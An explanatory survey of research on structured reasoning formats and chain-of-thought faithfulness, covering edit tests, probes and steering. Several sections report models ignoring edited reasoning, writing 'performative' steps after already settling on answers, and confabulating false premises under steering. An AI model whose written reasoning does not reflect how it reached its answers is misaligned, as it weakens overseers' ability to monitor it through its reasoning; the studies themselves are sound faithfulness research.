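On the full test, about three quarters of the model's graphs matched the correct graph exactly. Accuracy was 97.2% when the graph matched exactly and 91.1% when it contradicted itself. An error in one part of a graph often doesn't matter for a claim about another part, and the model could also use the facts to compensate.

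Some errors do more harm than others. In Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, models answered questions about short stories involving causes and probabilities, such as how many infected people take a medicine and recover. With a perfect graph, accuracy was 85.0%. Changing a single edge lowered it by different amounts:

| Change to the graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| One edge missing | 81.7% |
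| One false edge added | 76.8% |
| One edge reversed | 73.2% |

A missing edge leaves the model with less information, while a false or reversed edge misleads it. The model's accuracy was 60.9% with a randomly rewired graph and 65.3% with no graph.

When models built their own graphs, the method reached 80.7%, against 73.4% for a chain of thought designed for causal questions. The advantage was about 7 to 9 points under each of six kinds of added noise, such as irrelevant variables or missing values. The tests used a synthetic benchmark and GPT-4-generation models, so the gains may differ for current models. At least one of the paper's examples also looks faulty. In it, 10% of people are infected, but the paper gives 2.5% as the correct answer to a question about the infection rate. That figure seems to be the share who would still be infected after three days.

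### Can a strict format get in the way of reasoning?

Developers often ask for answers in formats such as JSON, which stores information in named fields, because other software can read them easily. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that such formats significantly reduce reasoning ability. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, they compared plain text with a request for JSON and a request for JSON with specified fields:

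| Model | Plain text | JSON, free choice of fields | JSON, specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

The drops are large, but they may not come from worse reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses to these problems had errors that stopped software from reading them. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reason field:

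```
{"answer": ..., "reason": ...}    the model answers directly
{"reason": ..., "answer": ...}    the model writes steps first
```

Reasoning that comes after the answer can't help the model reach it, so this test compared direct answering with a chain of thought as well as JSON with plain text. Formats did less harm on classification tasks, and sometimes helped, possibly because they limited the model to the permitted answers.

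Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, disputed the paper's findings in *Say What You Mean*. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, agreed with him about Llama 3 8B and attributed the reported drop mostly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract the answers. But the post still concluded that structured output can hurt performance.

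Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer feature that guarantees the requested fields. With this feature, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain text. It did about one point worse on a second reasoning task and three points better on a third. All three differences were smaller than the variation between prompts in at least one of the two formats.

In the more recent causal graph study, Sun and colleagues forced GPT-5.4-mini to fill in the graph, and it wrote about 800 tokens of reasoning on six-variable questions instead of about 5,000. Its F1 was 74.7, almost 11 points below its baseline, and more than half of its graphs had no arrows. When they instructed it to fill in the graph but didn't force it to, it wrote longer reasoning again and its F1 rose to 88.6. Forcing made no detectable difference on a newer model, GPT-5.6.

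This suggests that a format does harm mainly when it cuts reasoning short. A simple remedy is to let the model reason first and apply the format afterwards, as the causal graph method does. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format. In the graph method, free reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 14 points but lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's score by 5, so it does not always help.

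### Training models to write structured steps

Researchers have also trained models to organise their own reasoning. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) split a million worked solutions to mathematics problems into steps. Each step had a "try" block with the original working and an "outcome" block with a short summary of its result. They then trained some models on these structured solutions and others on the original ones.

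The structured solutions raised Llama-Nemotron-8B's average score on seven tests from 71.0 to 73.6 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 63.6 to 68.7. About 90% of the Qwen gain came from two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, where a few extra correct answers change the score a lot. On GSM8K, a much larger test, the structured version of Qwen did slightly worse.

The researchers also trained Llama-Nemotron on solutions whose summaries contained only a repeated mask symbol. It scored 72.2, so almost half of the gain remained without readable summaries. The content of the summaries could account for the rest. But a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, so training on them may have transferred some information from that model to the smaller one, as may have happened with CURIOUS.

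The summaries preserved most of what the model needed, though they were only about 15% as long as the working. When the software deleted each block of working as soon as its summary was complete, the average score of the model, which the researchers had trained for this, fell from 73.6 to 67.2.

Training on a structure can also make a model worse. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write an answer, a critique and, if the critique found an error, a revised answer. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

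| Model | Before training | After imitating structured examples | After reinforcement learning as well | Best result without the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 29.2 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

Imitating the format lowered the scores of both Qwen models. They improved only after reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers, accurate critiques and useful revisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the structure produced most of the same improvement, so the structure added about one point. Its clearer benefit was that it shortened output by up to half compared with other methods.

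### Templates for checking code

Fixed formats can also make a model look for evidence it would otherwise have skipped. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked models to judge whether two changes to a program would give the same test results. The models could search and read the program's files but not run it. In one condition they reasoned freely, and in the other they filled in a template, stating what each change did, how each test would run, and what conclusion followed.

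One pair of changes altered how a program prints the last two digits of a year. The first change called `format`. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed this was the standard Python function and judged the changes equivalent. With the template, it traced the call and found that the program had its own `format`, which would crash when given a number.

On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps. On 200 more typical pairs, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 84.5% to 91.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study had no control with the same number of steps but no template, so it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of reading more code.

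The template helped less consistently on other tasks. On a benchmark of only 15 questions about code, Opus 4.5 rose from 78.3% to 87.0% with the template, while Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, at 84.2% and 84.8%. In a search for faulty lines across 90 bugs, Opus 4.5 located all the faults within five guesses for about four more bugs with the template than without it, while Sonnet 4.5 did so for one fewer.

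A model can fill in every field of the template and still make false claims. The paper describes the template as a certificate that prevents an agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, but in its error analysis, one of the main causes of the remaining errors was that the model assumed what a function did without fully tracing it, despite the instructions.

### When the format suits the task

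Sun and colleagues also tried typed graphs on two tasks that don't involve causation. StepGame describes the relative positions of objects and asks about two of them. CLUTRR describes some family relationships and asks about another. In both, the model turned the story into prose notes or a typed graph before seeing the question, then answered from its notes or graph without seeing the story again. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6, terra and luna.

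| Task | Model | Story, in one call | Prose notes | Typed graph | Correct graph supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame | terra | 99.7% | 70.6% | 83.1% | 94.2% |
| StepGame | luna | 99.4% | 19.4% | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| CLUTRR | terra | 69.1% | 70.6% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| CLUTRR | luna | 68.4% | 55.0% | 22.2% | 34.1% |

On StepGame, the graph did better than prose notes, but neither was worth using because the models were almost always right when they read the story and answered in one call. That call allowed a high level of internal reasoning, so it was not strictly direct answering. Luna scored 19.4% with prose notes, which is suspiciously low. Accurate notes should support nearly the same answers as the story, so probably either the notes lost facts or the procedure often failed, with each failure counted as an error.

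On CLUTRR, accuracy was only 34% even when the graph was correct. Suppose a graph records that Anna is Ben's sister and Ben is Carla's father. The model still has to combine the two relations to conclude that Anna is Carla's aunt. Most of the wrong answers given with correct graphs stated that there was no relation. A causal summary graph leaves the model less to work out, since its arrows already show which directions hold in every graph that fits. Influence graphs leave the final judgement to the model, which may be one reason the gains from CURIOUS were small.

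Before adopting a format, it is therefore useful to test how well the model answers when given a correct structure. If it still answers badly, as on CLUTRR, better graphs won't help, and the format or the way the model reads it has to change. If it answers well but does worse with its own structures, as on Corr2Cause, the effort should go into building better ones. Both results should also be compared with the model's answers from the question alone, which on StepGame were better than those with either the supplied structure or its own.

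## Does the answer change when the structure is edited?

Editing the structure sometimes changes the answer, but often the answer stays the same as long as the model can still see the question. Somov and colleagues ran the most detailed test with typed structures. When their largest model answered questions about computer code, its answers matched its own written trace of the program 74% of the time, but matched an edited trace only 16% of the time. An unchanged answer is not always a fault, because the edit may have introduced a mistake that the model is right to ignore.

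### Early tests on prose

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran edit tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. In one test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after four, the last three sentences probably made no difference. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

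They turned the results of each test into a score, which is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as it changes more often. These are four of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Score when steps are cut off | Score when a mistake is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
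| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the steps did not track how much the steps improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores in both tests, although the steps raised its accuracy by only about one point.

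Larger models usually depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight datasets, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, dependence fell as the problems got easier or the model got larger. This is probably because a model that can already answer a question needs written steps less. However, all the models came from one proprietary family, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the pattern holds for language models in general.

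Prose edits also have their own problem, which is that the edited steps can lead to an answer that is not among the options. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the chain arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. Because no option followed from the edited steps, the test can show that the answer changed but not that it changed correctly.

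### Edits with only one correct result

Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns the structure into an answer. Suppose a model grades a physics answer with a rubric that has three weighted items, and a researcher changes the second mark:

```
Rubric item              Weight   Model's mark   Edited mark
Names the force            2         true           true
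Gives the right formula    3         true           false
States the units           1         false          false

Score under rule C                 2 + 3 = 5         2
```

The physics answer stays the same, but a model that relies on the rubric should now give it a score of 2. If the model still gives 5, it probably didn't use the edited rubric. If it gives 3, it may have used the rubric but added wrongly.

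The four benchmarks use different structures and rules:

| Benchmark | Task | Structure | How the rule gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | grade a chemistry answer | checklist | count the items marked true |
| AVeriTeC | check a factual claim | yes-or-no questions | turn the marks into "supported" or "refuted" |
| TabFact | check a claim about a table | query | run the query |
| CRUXEval | work out what a Python function returns | trace of its variables | finish the calculation from the trace |

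The model first writes a structure and an answer. The researchers then edit the structure and put it back as though the model had written it. They end the text with words such as "Final grade", so the model has to answer immediately, with the original question still visible. With the standard prompt, the model isn't told that the structure may have been edited.

Two scores summarise the results:

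```
F_ID      = share of items where the first answer = C(model's own structure)

F_Strong  = share of items where the first answer = C(model's own structure)
            and the second answer = C(edited structure)

gap       = F_ID - F_Strong
```

Like the correlation reported for CURIOUS, a high F_ID is not good evidence that the answer depends on the structure, because a correct structure will agree with a correct answer even if the model worked out the answer separately. In one run of the causal graph study by Sun and colleagues, 98.7% of answers agreed with the model's graph, but 98.4% of the valid graphs they examined implied the correct answer. A model that never used its graph but usually answered correctly would have agreed with it almost as often.

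### Results on the four benchmarks

Somov and colleagues tested twelve openly available models, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The gap averaged roughly 20 points on three of the four benchmarks. The table shows two of the models:

| Benchmark | Model | Matches own structure (F_ID) | Matches edited structure | Matches both (F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Qwen 3 8B | 63% | 71% | 52% |
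| RiceChem | Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| AVeriTeC | Qwen 3 8B | 72% | 41% | 31% |
| AVeriTeC | Qwen 3 235B | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| TabFact | Qwen 3 8B | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| TabFact | Qwen 3 235B | 66% | 77% | 56% |
| CRUXEval | Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| CRUXEval | Qwen 3 235B | 74% | 16% | 15% |

The gap between F_ID and F_Strong exaggerates the effect of editing, because F_Strong requires two successes and F_ID only one. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly 80% of the time, both to its own structures and to edited ones, and its mistakes are independent. Its F_ID is 0.80 and its F_Strong is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, a gap of 16 points even though editing has no effect on its accuracy.

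Comparing the first two percentages in each row avoids this problem. On the chemistry checklists, the twelve models matched their own structure 63% of the time on average and the edited one 58% of the time, so most of the 18-point gap there seems to come from requiring two successes. On fact-checking, the average fell from 70% to 55%, which is harder to explain by that requirement.

The failure to follow edits is clearest for code traces, but mainly in the more capable models. Qwen 3 1.7B's answers matched its own trace and the edited one equally often, at 26%, while Qwen 3 235B's matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited one 16%. This resembles the pattern Lanham and colleagues found, since a model that can work out a function's result from its source code does not need the trace.

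On tables, oddly, the models' answers matched the edited queries more often than the ones the models had written. Many of the models' queries were probably wrong, so the researchers would often have replaced them with correct ones. A correct query gives the true answer, which the model can also find by reading the table, so such a match doesn't show that the model used the query.

Some low scores may reflect unreadable output. AVeriTeC has only two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed should agree with its checklist about half the time, but Llama 3.2 3B agreed only 13% of the time. This is more likely because it often failed to give a verdict in the expected form than because it consistently chose the wrong one.

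### Adding errors and correcting them

When the model's structure was right, the researchers introduced an error, for instance by changing one mark on a checklist. When it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct structure. Models were generally easier to mislead with an error than to correct.

The researchers made corrections only on items where the model had written a wrong structure. These items were probably harder for it, so if it answered directly from the question, it was likely to be wrong again, even though the question and the corrected structure support the same answer. A correction can also change several marks at once, whereas the errors the researchers added to checklists changed only one.

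One of the paper's two grading examples shows a successful correction. The model gave a grade of 6, the researchers supplied a corrected checklist with two items marked true, and the model changed the grade to 2. The paper describes the original checklist as supporting a 6, but only four of its items are true, so the grade already disagreed with the checklist before the researchers edited it.

A teacher who notices that a model has wrongly marked a rubric item as true will expect the grade to fall after changing the item to false. If the correction does not change the grade, checking the rubric has not given the teacher control over the result.

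### Letting software apply the rule

A model might give the wrong answer after an edit because it ignored the structure, or because it tried to apply the rule and made a mistake. To distinguish these, Somov and colleagues had a software tool apply the rule. The model only had to copy the structure into a tool call, and the tool returned the answer.

With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. It stayed larger when small models graded chemistry answers, at 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B, apparently because they had trouble writing the tool call correctly. The size of the improvement is less certain than the final gap. For Qwen 3 8B on fact-checking, the gap without the tool was 63 points in the tool study, but the paper's main results imply 41.

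In general, Somov and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of applying the rule. For code traces, however, they conclude that capable models actively bypass the trace and compute the answer from the source code, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The tool experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the model no longer has to apply the rule and can no longer answer from the question.

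The difficulty of the remaining step is better evidence. In the paper's example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given an input of 3, the correct trace contains `y = 4`, and the function returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to `y = 7`, so the model only had to double 7. If most edits left calculations this easy, difficulty can't explain why Qwen 3 235B fell from 74% to 16%, and the model bypassing the trace is a better explanation.

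For fact-checking, the explanation may be that models haven't learned which combinations of checklist answers make a claim supported. The fixed instructions printed in the paper call for a verdict based on the checklist but don't include this rule, so a model apparently has to infer it from the examples in the prompt. The researchers also suggest that models tend not to revise a verdict, which would be a form of bypass. Both problems may contribute.

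Making the answer follow the structure also had a cost. These are average accuracies across the twelve models:

| Benchmark | Model applies the rule | Tool applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

The tool returns whatever the structure implies, even if the structure is wrong. In an extreme case, Falcon 3 7B scored 86% on claims about tables when it answered directly, 56% when it wrote a query first, and 20% when the tool ran the query. The model could apparently judge most of the claims but not write reliable queries, so bypassing its own queries had made it more accurate.

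### Telling or training a model to follow the structure

A model may ignore an edited structure because the prompt doesn't say that the structure takes priority. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. One warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to follow the structure if it conflicted with the question. The other told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense.

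The researchers call the improvement limited and inconsistent, which is fair on average. On fact-checking, average F_Strong rose only from 46% to 51% with the strongest prompt. But some of the larger models improved much more:

| Model | F_Strong, standard prompt | F_Strong, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 75% |
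| Qwen 3 235B | 10% | 1% |

For the three models that improved, some of the original failures probably came from uncertainty about whether to follow the structure or the evidence. Qwen 3 235B's collapse probably has another cause. With the same prompt, its accuracy on unedited items fell from 40% to zero. The task has only two possible verdicts, so a score of zero would be very unlikely if the model were still giving readable answers.

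The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the rejected one kept the original answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3 8B: F_Strong | Qwen 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: F_Strong | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy |
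|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% → 73% | 30% → 30% | 27% → 29% | 17% → 34% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 29% | 63% → 92% | 26% → 29% | 72% → 71% |
| TabFact | 19% → 26% | 46% → 79% | 17% → 18% | 46% → 76% |
| CRUXEval | 30% → 37% | 46% → 59% | 22% → 34% | 24% → 49% |

F_Strong rose by more than 12 points in only one of the eight cases and fell in one, although Somov and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial. Llama's gain of 12 points on code traces is also uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 14 points across three training runs.

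Accuracy often rose more than dependence on the structure did. On fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose by 29 points, and its answers agreed with its own checklists 93% of the time, up from 72%. But F_Strong fell slightly, so the gap between agreement and F_Strong grew from 41 to 64 points. Someone who looked only at unedited outputs would have concluded that the model had become much more faithful to its checklist.

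### Why hiding the question makes such a difference

Hiding the question prevents the model from answering directly from it. This is probably why answers followed Sun and colleagues' swapped causal graphs in 90% of cases when the original facts were hidden, but in only 28% when they were visible. When the model can see both, the graph and the facts support different answers, so the result depends on which influences the model more. The model is likely to rely on the question when the question is easy, and on the structure when it can't reach an answer without it.

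When the model can still see the question, editing the structure therefore tests whether the structure can outweigh other evidence. In ordinary use, the structure and the question usually agree, so the test creates an unusual situation.

### Can it be right to ignore an edited structure?

In the LessWrong post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that failing an edit test may be sensible. He imagines that someone asks you which language people in Paris speak most. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to give the answer. If you say "French", which is true, an edit test would count your answer as unfaithful because what you had apparently said implies "Italian".

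The objection applies most clearly to easy questions, where a model can recognise the mistake. It could also help explain why larger models seem less faithful, since more questions are easy for them. The test also inserts text that the model might never have written, so the model's response may reveal little about the reasoning it normally writes.

An account can be accurate even if editing it does not change the answer, because the model may have worked out the answer internally and then described how it did so. Conversely, an answer could depend on information hidden in the account's choice of words rather than on the words' ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues found little sign of this, since rewording the steps hardly affected accuracy.

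The post compares this with experiments inside the model. When researchers change one internal component, later ones sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes. They do not conclude from this that the first component normally does nothing.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat every failed edit test as a sign of deception or a misleading explanation, but it doesn't explain all the failures. If models rejected edits only because they were wrong, they should readily accept corrections, but Somov and colleagues found that it was harder to get models to follow corrections. A model may still treat a correct structure as mistaken, but then ignoring it is an error rather than good judgement.

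The objection is also weaker when a user has a good reason to override the model. If a teacher decides that an answer deserves credit for its units, the model should use the teacher's mark even if it would have given a different one. Some of the larger models followed edits more often when the prompt gave the structure priority. A model that ignores the edit despite that instruction is not doing what the user asked.

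### Edit tests on reasoning models

The same dispute arises over the long drafts that reasoning models write. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines both the reasoning within the draft and the step from draft to answer. To test that step, the researchers give a model the question with an altered draft, then extract the final answer from what the model writes next.

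They accept that a model that departs from the draft has not necessarily failed. They reply that they want to be able to monitor and control models through their drafts, so they care more about consistent behaviour than about correct answers. This is a reasonable aim, but it changes what the test can establish. An inconsistent answer shows that changing the draft does not reliably control the model, but not that the model's original draft was false.

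The study tests six openly available models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and on a set of factual questions from MMLU. To compare the models fairly, the researchers report combined results on drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Every model works from the same material, but those results are better evidence of how a model treats a draft it is given than of how it uses its own. One pair of models differs by an extra round of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, which allows a more direct test of how such training affects faithfulness.

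*RFEval* (2026) extends edit tests to proprietary reasoning models. It inserts counterfactual reasoning and separates the consistency of the original response from faithfulness after the intervention, much as Somov and colleagues separate F_ID from F_Strong. Because prose has no fixed rule that turns reasoning into an answer, *RFEval* uses a language model to identify the position a response takes, and checks that model's judgements against people's. An apparent failure could therefore come from the judging model misreading the prose, which can't happen when the structure is a checklist and the rule is to count the marks.

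## Has the model settled on its answer before it writes the steps?

Sometimes it has. On questions that need recognition or recall, researchers can often predict a model's answer from its internal activations before it writes any steps. When a problem takes several calculations, the results tend to appear inside the model only as it writes the steps. Misleading steps can still change an answer the model had settled on early. How hard the question is explains much of the variation between studies, but several results don't fit this pattern.

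### Looking for an answer inside the model

As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model has already decided that a falling glass broke. They give the model many such questions, record its activations just before it starts writing steps, and note its final answers. They then train the probe to predict those answers from the activations, and test it on new questions. If the probe does well, the activations contained information that predicts the answer before the model wrote any steps.

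That doesn't mean the model used it. A probe might pick up the idea of a pillow, which predicts "did not break" whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion. A model can also compute a value and then not use it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examined arithmetic problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, and often found that a probe had read the correct value at an earlier point.

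In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features that were active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. The overlap was generally high in all five models. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

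To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information. One way is steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a particular answer. Another is activation patching, which Brauer and colleagues used on rows of dots. In the glass example, a researcher could copy the activations at one step of a run about a tile floor into the same step of a run about a pillow. If the answer changes to "broke", the information at that step influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the information may still matter, because the model could also have got it from elsewhere in the text.

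### Predicting the answer before the first step

The strongest evidence that a model settles on its answer early comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The paper tests five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

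To build their probe, they averaged the model's activations at the last token before the steps, once for questions it went on to answer "yes" and once for those it answered "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with the direction from the "no" average to the "yes" average. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" a higher score than one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

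The table gives the range across the five models. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 correct answers per model and task, replaced the steps with three dots or with misleading steps, and measured how often the answer changed.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from steps (points) | Changed with dots | Changed with misleading steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | -10 to +12 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
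| Social norms | 0.99 to 1.00 | -1 to +3 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

On anachronisms and social norms, the probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly. Gemma 2 2B judged only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe's AUC for the model's own answers was 0.997. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the mistakes too, rather than just detecting the right answer, unless many of the mistakes were unreadable responses.

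But the last column makes it hard to say that the models had settled on their answers. All five changed more than half of their anachronism answers when they were given misleading steps that supported the opposite answer, even though they had reached their original answers before the steps.

The logic results also show why a low probe score is poor evidence that the model has no answer yet. Three of the models kept at least 98% of their correct answers when dots replaced the steps, though their probes reached only about 0.7. These models could apparently produce those answers without the steps, so either the information was present in a form the probe couldn't detect, or the model could compute it quickly once it had to answer.

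### What a steered model writes

Cox and colleagues then used the same direction to steer the models. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they shifted its activations toward the opposite answer by adding a multiple of this direction at every token it wrote. For comparison, they shifted the activations equally far in a random direction at right angles to the first.

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than the random push in every case, most clearly in the two largest models. The random push also changed many answers, often nearly 50%, as we would expect on yes-or-no questions if a large enough push left the model guessing.

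The steered models still wrote steps before their answers. In one example, a model had correctly labeled a sentence about Lionel Messi taking a free throw as implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and labeled the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model writes something false and the answer follows from it. In another example, the model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. The researchers call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them.

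Confabulation is the more worrying of the two for anyone reading the steps, because the reasoning is coherent and only the fact is wrong. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the responses. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as incoherent reasoning, in which the steps contain a false premise and the answer doesn't follow from them either. Incoherent reasoning became more common with stronger steering, which suggests that many of the answers changed partly because the model was no longer reasoning well.

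Steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that point without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are agnostic about whether they edited an early commitment. They could have tested this by stopping the steering just before the answer. They also suggest that the direction represents a general idea, such as "impossible", more than "my answer is no". For anachronisms, that idea may arise as soon as the model reads "iPhone".

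### Answers that form as the model writes

Kudo and colleagues found the opposite pattern on arithmetic. Their problems define variables in terms of one another, as in this one:

```
A = 1 + B,  B = 2 + C,  C = 1 + 2;   A = ?
```

The model has to work out C, then B, then A. It first sees three solved examples, then writes out each substitution before the answer. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable. They kept every sum in the test problems out of training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 1 + 2 is 3.

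For Qwen2.5-7B, these are the best results that any probe achieved before and after the steps began:

| Variable | Before the steps | During the steps |
|---|---|---|
| C (one calculation) | 50.6% | 100% |
| B (two calculations) | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (three calculations) | 18.1% | 100% |

Each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. On a version of the problem with two calculations, the final answer was also unreadable before the steps in all nine models tested, which had between 3 and 34 billion parameters. In another version, one variable wasn't needed for the answer, and the model apparently didn't compute it, since no probe read its value with more than 44% accuracy.

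The researchers also used patching, and found that replacing activations in the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing those in the original problem after the steps had been written could not. The answer depended most on the last few steps, each of which depended on the one before. This is good evidence that the model's answers to these problems depended on the steps it wrote. The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because every problem of a given type had exactly the same form and the examples showed the model which steps to write.

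### The same model on easier and harder questions

These two studies used different models, tasks and probes, and any of those differences could explain why they disagree. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easier and harder questions within the same two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

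At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations so far.
- A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

If the first two methods can predict the answer and the third can't, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

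On the MMLU questions, the probe and the interruption were far ahead of the text from the start. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers summarised this by comparing how quickly the probe and the text reader improved over the course of a chain. A score near zero means that they improved at the same rate:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
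| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the explanation almost perfectly. GPT-OSS fits less well, since its score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. The score also does not measure a constant gap between the probe and the text, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout.

On the same MMLU questions, a probe could read the answer early in the chain of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In a smaller version with 1.5 billion, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. How early the answer is readable therefore seems to depend on how hard the question is for the particular model.

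If the model settles on an answer early, much of the later text may be unnecessary. The researchers tested this by stopping the model once the probe's confidence reached 95%. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of them work, reports that this saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy, so even on these hard questions, about a third of the text came after the model could already answer. Goodfire says that continuing may still be sensible if accuracy matters more than cost, and that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception.

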